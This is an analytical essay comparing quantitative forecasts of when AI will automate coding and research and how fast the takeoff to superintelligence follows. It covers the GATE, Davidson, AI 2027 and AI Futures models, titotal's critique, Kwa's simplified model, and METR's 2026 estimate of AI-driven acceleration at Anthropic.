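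GATE also builds in a link between the gap and the requirement. The default requirement for automating all tasks is 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025. The default gap is 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders. Across the gap, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly from 10% to 100%, or about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude. Lowering the requirement a thousandfold therefore narrows the gap to 4.3 orders. It also makes full automation cheaper to reach, which gives the planner a reason to invest more and brings its date forward further.

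Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The technical paper estimates that actual spending on computing in 2024 was around $200 billion. The planner spends so much because full automation would take over work for which people earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching it even slightly sooner is very valuable. In the model, world growth exceeds 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of tasks.

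Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and tested three changes that might make the model's results less extreme. Letting developers capture only part of the benefit of their research hardly changed the initial investment. Adding doubt about whether AI can ever automate more than 30% of tasks cut investment from 24% of output to about 15%. When they also stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks, growth at 40% automation was still 12%.

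They take the remaining discrepancy as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as much evidence against the model, because investors may doubt that more computing power will automate tasks on the schedule the planner assumes. Making spending depend on expected returns removes one inconsistency, but if the planner overestimates those returns, the model's figures for investment, computing power, automation and growth will all be too high. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as further work.

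### What newer figures imply

Davidson's speeds now look too low, mainly because he followed Cotra in assuming slow progress in algorithms. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7 times a year, or about one order of magnitude, which is twice the average in his simple calculation. At that rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 3.9 years instead of eight, before any extra speed-up from AI. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute reaches 10³² in about 2029 and 10³⁶ in about 2033. The second date is three years later than the one from Crox's recalculation of the full model.

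The low requirements can already be tested. When Davidson's report came out, Kokotajlo reran the model with a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and software returns twice as high. He also cut the gap to two orders of magnitude, reasoning that a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap. In that run, AI could do 32% of AI research tasks in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028. On the trend above, however, effective compute passed 3 × 10²⁹ during 2026, and AI still can't do every cognitive task. Either the requirement is higher, or the efficiency gains that researchers measure on particular tasks overstate the gains for AI in general. The same trend reaches 10³¹ in late 2027, which will test that requirement too. Kokotajlo's 32% is harder to check because there is no agreed list of research tasks.

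GATE's default requirement should probably be lower too. It comes from Cotra's estimates, which assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. The paper's explanation of the default mentions no adjustment. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the requirement should be about 240 times lower, or roughly 10³⁴. The gap would then shrink from 5.9 orders of magnitude to 4.6, so this one correction would shorten both the timeline and the takeoff.

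### Objections to a single scale

Both models assume that enough effective compute will automate any task. Critics doubt that one number can represent so many kinds of progress. *GATE*'s technical paper acknowledges that some algorithmic advances only let existing abilities be achieved with less compute, while others make new ones possible, and that its single scale doesn't distinguish between them. It also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. GATE's default requirement implies a run of about 10³⁰ actual FLOP, even with algorithms at their assumed ceiling and as much computation as possible shifted from training to use. The limit could therefore delay the last stages of automation without affecting the early ones, which would lengthen takeoff.

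The mapping from compute to tasks is just as uncertain. GATE has a fixed list of tasks in a fixed order of difficulty and doesn't distinguish mental from physical work. The model also fixes how well human and AI work complement each other, which Golub considered a significant limitation because an AI that assists experts today might supervise them later. Davidson's wide range for the gap covers some of this uncertainty, but progress is smooth for every gap in that range. He put the chance of a sudden jump worth ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

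Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed GATE, thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. Even its very aggressive scenarios were much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He also pointed out that it omits the computing power used for experiments, although he believed companies spent more on experiments than on training their final models. Davidson's model includes experiments as a possible bottleneck for software research. One reader of his post argued that this bottleneck could matter enormously, because finding the right design for AGI might take very many failed full-size attempts.

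Potlogea and Ho respond that sceptics find GATE too aggressive and AI researchers find it too conservative. That is a weak defence, since errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. Epoch AI also gives a better answer, which is that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions, are not Epoch AI's own forecasts, and are more useful for the general pattern than for exact numbers.

Another reader asked Davidson why people would hand over nearly all AI research before they trusted the systems. He replied that he was forecasting when AI could do the research, not when companies would let it. Considering only capability works for the endpoint of his forecast but not for the feedback loop, because AI speeds up research only if companies use it. Davidson acknowledges that his model includes no delay between developing and deploying AI. He expects the delay to be short within AI companies,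 and he lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for this and other frictions.

Neither model includes data, the omission that matters most for the link between timeline and takeoff. Davidson suggests that a fuller version would measure a gap in compute and data together. In that version, developers might have enough computing power for the hardest tasks years before they had suitable data or practice environments. A low compute requirement would still bring forward the automation of the first 20% of tasks, but it would no longer shorten the wait for the rest by much.

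## AI 2027: separate forecasts for timeline and takeoff

Unlike Davidson and Epoch AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) estimates the timeline and the takeoff separately, with different methods. It tells the story of a fictional American company that automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Two technical forecasts accompany the story, one for the timeline and one for the takeoff.

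The story's overall timing was chosen before the timeline and takeoff forecasts were written. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland explains that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the median had moved later by the time they published. They wrote the forecasts late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained their reasoning. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

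A forecaster also can't build a story by choosing the most likely event for each month. Lifland gives the example of a 3% monthly chance that something extraordinary happens. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading company will have a Superhuman Coder. This is an AI system that the company could use, with 5% of its computing power, to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem interferes.

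The first method in AI 2027's timelines forecast extends METR's measurements of AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025, the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Lifland thought a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, or 20,000 hours, on METR's kind of task. That is 80,000 times as long, or about 16.3 doublings, which would take about 73 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

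Lifland gave this steady growth a probability of 45%. He gave another 45% to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the same 16 doublings take 37 months. He gave the remaining 10% to slowing growth, in which the doublings take 14 years. Jurkovic required a horizon of about six weeks, roughly 80 times shorter than Lifland's. With accelerating growth, this shorter requirement brings the date forward by only eight months, because the last doublings are the fastest.

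The simulation then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, and shortens the total to account for AI's help with research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the point when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR designed to take about eight hours each. The forecasters then listed what would still separate such an AI from a Superhuman Coder and estimated how long each gap would take to close. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives their medians in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

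| Gap | What AI must now handle | Lifland (80% range) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take people a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files with over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
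| Specialisation | The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 43 | 33 | 75 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so every estimate is conditional on AI having closed the earlier gaps. To account for this in the feedback gap, Lifland first estimated the whole difficulty of working without tests, then cut it to between 10% and 50% of that, because an AI that can complete huge coding projects must already cope with much poor feedback.

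As with Carlsmith's premises, the errors in such conditional estimates can still be correlated. Lifland and Jurkovic write that they drew the gap lengths "with a positive correlation", because the difficulties probably have something in common, and a footnote gives the coefficient as 0.7. They simulated the time-horizon gap separately. For the other six, Lifland's ranges give approximately these totals:

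| Correlation | Median total | 80% range | Chance of less than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just over 40 months | 19 to 130 months | 2–3% |
| 0.7 | 30 months | 6 to 150 months | 23% |
| 1 | 25 months | 4 to 150 months | 30% |

The average total is 68 months in every row. In the aircraft example, correlation widened the range and barely changed the middle, but here it also brings the median forward by about a year because the ranges are so lopsided. One very long gap is enough to make the total long, and if the gaps are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six exceeds its 90th percentile. When the gaps are correlated, the long ones tend to occur together, which leaves many runs in which all six are short. Independent draws would therefore have nearly eliminated the early dates that made the forecast famous. AI's help with research then shortens all of these totals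 in calendar time.

The second method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Their overall forecasts, which allow for influences outside the models, were 2030, 2028 and 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters say their overall forecast is a year later mainly because of the chance that governments intervene, or that leading companies suffer setbacks or don't make a Superhuman Coder their top priority.

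### From the Superhuman Coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts where the timeline forecast ends, with the arrival of the Superhuman Coder. It assumes that this happens in March 2027, as in the story, and that the computing power for training stays fixed after that. The table gives its estimates for each stage.

| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Human-only time to the next milestone | Research speed-up |
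|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 – March 2028) | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 – 2034) | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 – after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

The Superintelligent AI Researcher is twice as far above a company's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher.

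During the first stage, the speed-up rises from 5x to 25x and averages about 10x, so four years of human work take about five months. The 15% chance that the first Superhuman Coder is already a Superhuman AI Researcher lowers the median to under four months. The next two stages have medians of about four and two months. The three medians total about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months because these ranges are also skewed toward longer times.

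Kokotajlo and Lifland linked the stages through the difficulty of research. They assumed that a company has accumulated ten years' worth of research when AI matches its median researcher, and that people alone would need T more years to make AI match its best. If every doubling of total research brings the same improvement, and the next milestone is twice as many doublings away, then

human-only years to the next milestone = (10 + T) × ((10 + T) / 10)² − (10 + T)

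With their median of five years for T, this gives 19 years. A T of one year gives 2.3 years and a T of 25 years gives 394, so the uncertainty in T accounts for the wide range in the table. They also gave T a correlation of 0.8 with the human-only time for the first stage, so a slow first stage tends to be followed by a much slower second one.

Splitting caused a different problem in the speed-up estimates, where multiplying separate gains seemed to give too high a total. For the Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied the gains from better choice of experiments, smaller experiments, fewer bugs and so on. The product was 417, which they thought too high. In a survey, five current or former employees of AI companies were asked directly how much faster research would go with 30 very fast AI copies of each colleague. Their answers averaged about 5, but their estimates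 for the separate gains multiplied to about 14. The gains probably overlap, because several are ways of getting more out of scarce computing power, and each of these saves less once the others are in place.

Two other methods gave 26 and 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one.

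### What a single starting date leaves out

Lifland's overall median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, three years after the starting date used in the takeoff forecast. To forecast the date of superintelligence, he would need a takeoff forecast for every plausible starting date.

Suppose the Superhuman Coder has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, if it does, takeoff has a 50% chance of lasting less than a year. The published forecast is compatible with that second chance being either lower or higher for later arrivals. If it falls to 30%, the overall chance of takeoff lasting less than a year is 36%. If it rises to 70%, because more computing power has built up, the overall chance is 64%.

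Assuming that the Superhuman Coder arrives by March 2027 also makes a slow takeoff less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that most barriers to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would also have blocked the coder. For example, if AI has to learn much more efficiently before it can do either job, the coder won't arrive by March 2027. The takeoff estimate would therefore be too fast for someone who thinks these barriers may delay the coder until the 2030s and still not be fully solved by then.

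The assumption of fixed computing power has the opposite effect. It hardly matters in a takeoff of a few months, but in the slowest runs, which reach superintelligence after 2100, it means companies add no training compute for over 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation, along with their use of single values for the research speed-ups.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the timeline forecast, mainly of its accelerating curve. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in late 2028 whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

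*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) argues that changing the starting horizon requires changing the doubling time too, because the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. If the horizon today were 15 seconds, AI would be six doublings further back on the same curve, and its current doubling time would be 8.4 months. The horizon would then become infinite after 84 months. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it means that varying the model's inputs one at a time gives misleading results.

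titotal found little evidence in METR's 11 data points that growth in AI time horizons accelerates, and drew six curves that arguably fit them, with dates for the Superhuman Coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked this demonstration and agreed that their original case for acceleration was underdeveloped. They now give acceleration a probability of more than 45%. Their first reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady growth can never reach. Their second is that skills such as planning and correcting mistakes should carry over from long tasks to even longer ones. The first reason implies that growth must accelerate at some point, but not that it will do so before the Superhuman Coder arrives.

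titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug. The simulation was supposed to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, which is the speed-up minus 1. Halfway between speed-ups of 1.1 and 8.5, this gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

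The code interpolated the whole speed-up instead, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing this moved the median about nine months later.

Another of titotal's objections is that the estimates for different gaps aren't linked. Lifland estimated the engineering complexity gap by assuming that the time horizon would be doubling every three months. But the simulation already uses a doubling time of about three months at the start of the time-horizon gap. If growth is accelerating, the doubling time should be roughly half that by the time AI reaches the next gap. titotal also noticed that the simulation never uses the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters had set the RE-Bench dates by judgement, and they agreed to make this clearer.

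The fixes, together with corrections suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the forecasters themselves, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's view that the model was bad and that nobody should base decisions on it, because they thought the alternative was intuition alone. The new median is well inside the original 80% range, which ran to 2039, but the model gives little support to any particular year, since checking it moved the median by more than two years.

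### Why the newer model was five years later

Later in December 2025, the forecasters replaced both forecasts with a joint model and explained why it gave later dates. With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating growth, the original time-horizon method puts the Superhuman Coder in January 2027, and the new model puts it in December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from automated research before the Superhuman Coder | 2 years |
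| New estimates for other inputs, mainly the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | 1 year |

The two years for automated research have two causes. The forecasters lowered the speed-ups they expected from AI along the way, and about half of that reduction came from fixing the interpolation bug. They also found that the old model had left out diminishing returns.

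The old model measured the remaining distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If AI doubled the speed of research, progress in the model was twice as fast for as long as the speed-up lasted. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so faster research also uses them up faster. Suppose the total research done so far doubles every two years, each doubling makes software one step better, and AI then permanently doubles the amount of research done each year.

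| Years from now | Steps without AI's help | Steps in the old model | Steps with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 5.0 |

In the old model, the lead that AI provides keeps growing. With diminishing returns, the lead approaches an upper limit of one step, equal to two years of ordinary progress. To keep progress at twice its old speed, AI would have to speed up research more and more.

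The old model did not link two sub-questions: how much AI will speed up research, and how much improvement a given amount of research will produce. It fixed the second answer at its 2024 value, whatever the first was. Each estimate could have been reasonable on its own, but dividing the remaining distance by the speed-up gave a date that was too early, and the error grew with the speed-up.

The same forecasters had allowed for diminishing returns in the takeoff forecast, where the formula with T depends on them, but not in the timeline forecast published alongside it. A single model covering both periods would have made this inconsistency hard to miss. Lifland's May 2025 update had already brought the assumption from Davidson's model into the timeline forecast, which added 13 months to the median from the time-horizon method and eight months to the median from the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

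### The scenario against reality

The scenario makes many concrete predictions that can be checked directly against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The measures differed widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as a curve the forecasters had publicised by mistake. The overall figure also depends on how the measures are grouped. Averages over categories ranged from 58% to 66%,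 while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation stretches the one-year takeoff to 18 months because the timeline was slow, as if timeline and takeoff speed were perfectly correlated. In his own forecast at the time, however, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2029 for full coding automation and still expected takeoff to last about a year.

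By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and averaging method. The speed-up of AI research was still well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

In November, that same measure moved ahead of the scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If METR is right, the forecasters overcorrected in December 2025 when they reduced the speed-ups they expected before the Superhuman Coder. The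 correction for diminishing returns still stands because it concerns how much progress a given speed-up produces.

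## The AI Futures Model: a joint forecast and its revision by new evidence

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which replaced *AI 2027*'s two forecasts with one model of the whole period from today's coding tools to superintelligence. Each run of the simulation gives both a date for automated coding and the takeoff that follows. Evidence about the speed of AI research in late 2026 could therefore change both forecasts.

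### Three stages

The coding stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the original version, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The simulation calculates how much effective compute that takes and how soon a leading company will have it. It accounts for an eventual slowdown in the growth of chips and staff, and for AI's help with research. That help is limited because the company still needs computing power to run experiments, even if AI writes the code for them quickly.

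The next stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. By then AI also needs what the forecasters call "research taste", the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI's research taste is already good when the Automated Coder arrives, or if that taste improves quickly.

In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves itself, up to an assumed limit of intelligence. In some runs, AI reaches superintelligence within months. In others, self-improvement stalls, and further progress requires more computing power.

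These runs differ mainly in how long each doubling of the research speed-up takes compared with the one before. The forecasters calculate this ratio from three inputs: how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's, how fast AI's judgement improves with effective compute, and how fast new ideas get harder to find. They count only improvements in judgement, assuming no extra computing power or better coding.

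With *AI 2027*'s median inputs, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings (a thousandfold speed-up) take less than ten months. In the new model, the median ratio with Lifland's inputs is 1.2, so the same ten doublings take six and a half years. Growing computing power shortens this in practice, but the new model still has a slower median takeoff than *AI 2027*. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

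### Early coders and fast takeoffs

Doublings at least as fast as those in *AI 2027* occur in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach the Superhuman Coder in 2027. Runs with such fast doublings are therefore about 2.6 times as likely as other runs to reach it that year. If 10% of all runs reached the Superhuman Coder in 2027, 3.5% of all runs would have both fast doublings and a Superhuman Coder that year. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give 1.7%, about half as much.

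This link has two sources. First, some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the coder arrives, which would connect the two periods even if the computer drew every input independently. Second, the forecasters set a correlation between progress in coding and progress in research judgement. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave a reason to expect such a correlation. Early test results suggested that AI's research judgement was closer to human level than he had thought, and he took this as evidence that human-level coding was closer too.

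Kokotajlo doubted the overall pattern from the start. He thought that computing power would accumulate during a long wait, and that the first methods to reach the milestones would use it inefficiently. AI researchers could then make large gains just by removing the waste. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than new measurements.

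The forecasters later simulated training runs explicitly, which made very fast takeoffs less likely because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Halstead made further adjustments by hand while preserving the link between timeline and takeoff. He first set a minimum or maximum takeoff length for some simulation runs. He then reweighted the runs by coding date to match his own, less confident timeline, which kept each takeoff paired with its date. Combining his timeline with the average takeoff distribution would have made the two independent.

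### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR wrote METR's simpler alternative in February 2026, in about 15 hours. It consists of two equations:

yearly increase in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, L is the amount of human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks.

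The first equation describes research. As in Davidson's model, once AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour. But α is small, and at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, ten times the labour raises research output only 1.6 times, because experiments also need computing power. The higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find.

The second equation relates automation to effective compute, and v determines how steeply automation rises as effective compute grows. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation then takes about 1,000 times more effective compute at the low end of that range and 240 million times more at the high end. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 years or 7.5 years, respectively.

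Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. The date depends most on v, the speed of automation, and β, which measures how steeply returns diminish. He concluded that only slow automation together with steep diminishing returns would push it past 2036. He drew the inputs independently from triangular distributions. If these peak in the middle of their ranges, 1/v has about a 10% chance of exceeding 3.6 and β a 4% chance of exceeding 0.9. The chance of both is 0.4% if the inputs are independent, but it could be as high as 4% if they are correlated, for example because AI research is harder than expected in both respects.

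The simplification mainly limits what the model can show about takeoff. Kwa doesn't separate research judgement from coding, so his equations can't represent an AI that chooses experiments better than any person. Automation approaches 100% without reaching it, and the time horizon can't grow faster and faster on its own. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, but they also mean that his model can't be used to test whether an early date makes a fast takeoff more likely.

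Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". His date of 2032 is close to Lifland's December 2025 median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder, which shows that the extra 25 parameters don't change the date much. But his estimate isn't independent, because he based his inputs on other timeline models and on asking around, and his path for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

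### Three estimates of one input

The forecasters revised their inputs twice in 2026 before the November evidence. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

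By August, the AI Futures Project had added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. Uplift was the forecasters' favourite, because it is much clearer what uplift an Automated Coder should provide than what time horizon it should have. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially, so that in the simplest version

months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

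Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times faster. The table shows how the date depends on the other two inputs.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to go | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 (average in an Anthropic staff survey from April) | 3.5 months | 9 | mid-2027 |
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | spring 2030 |

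The revenue method is similar. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company with an Automated Coder.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and they differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.

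Even the separate inputs overlap a good deal. Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon in April in response to how useful a coding model seemed, which coding uplift also measures. He partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time of uplift. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before settling his own inputs.

The forecasters mix the three methods' results, so agreement between the methods doesn't make the combined forecast narrower than the individual ones. If all three produce the same distribution, the mixture is that distribution. Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly by hand afterwards. That is reasonable only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent, and within three months there was evidence that they were not.

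### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with access to the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the work. They held some 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR estimates that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

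The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for this difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

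METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

### From a doubled pace to a factor of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues use METR's two figures, a doubled pace and an 80% share of the increase due to AI, to calculate that AI sped up the pace by a factor of 1.7. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. Splitting the doubling in the same 80/20 proportion on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which also rounds to 1.7.

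The result is sensitive to both figures.

| Pace compared with the past | Share of the increase due to AI | AI-driven factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 |

The two figures also depend on each other. If Anthropic's true pace is only 1.3 times its old pace, ordinary causes such as a few good algorithms could explain most of the increase, and AI's share is probably well below 80%. If that share were 50%, the AI-driven factor would be 1.13. A forecaster who varies the pace but keeps the share at 80% will therefore overestimate the low end of the range.

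A factor of 1.7 for overall progress implies a much larger gain for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that overall progress has doubled in pace and calculates how much faster software must be improving. Training compute is still growing at about its old rate, so the extra progress has to come from software. If software accounted for half of past progress, it must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it accounted for two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

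Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in software, or four to nine times. Diminishing returns raise this to perhaps ten times after several months, which Cotra pictures as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, of twelve times.

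This result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. With an exponent of 0.2 for labour, as in Kwa's model, tripling research output through labour alone would take 243 (3⁵) times as much labour. Kwa and Cotra differ partly because Kwa counts extra workers and Cotra means faster ones, and ten people get less done than one person given ten times as long.

A tenfold gain would also have exceeded what Kwa's model predicted, because it implies that AI has automated at least 90% of research tasks. Even if that share started at 50% in January 2026, the top of his range, reaching 90% would take a 27-fold increase in effective compute with the fastest automation he allowed. At his starting growth rate, effective compute grows about sevenfold in nine months.

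The AI Futures Model did no better. In August, Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Some of the evidence was already public. In a July note, Kwa (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagreed.

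### Keeping only the runs that fit

To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its input distributions unchanged and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate for November 2026. This is conditional probability applied to a simulation. Each input's updated distribution is its distribution among the remaining runs, so nobody has to decide how much each input should change.

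Suppose AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times only if its coding and its research judgement are both ahead of expectations, and each has an independent 20% chance of being ahead. Only 4% of runs then match an observed speedup of 1.7 times, and both abilities are ahead in all of them. Suppose also that a takeoff of under a year has a 60% chance if judgement is ahead and a 20% chance if it isn't. Evidence about the present speedup then raises the overall probability of such a takeoff from 28% to 60%.

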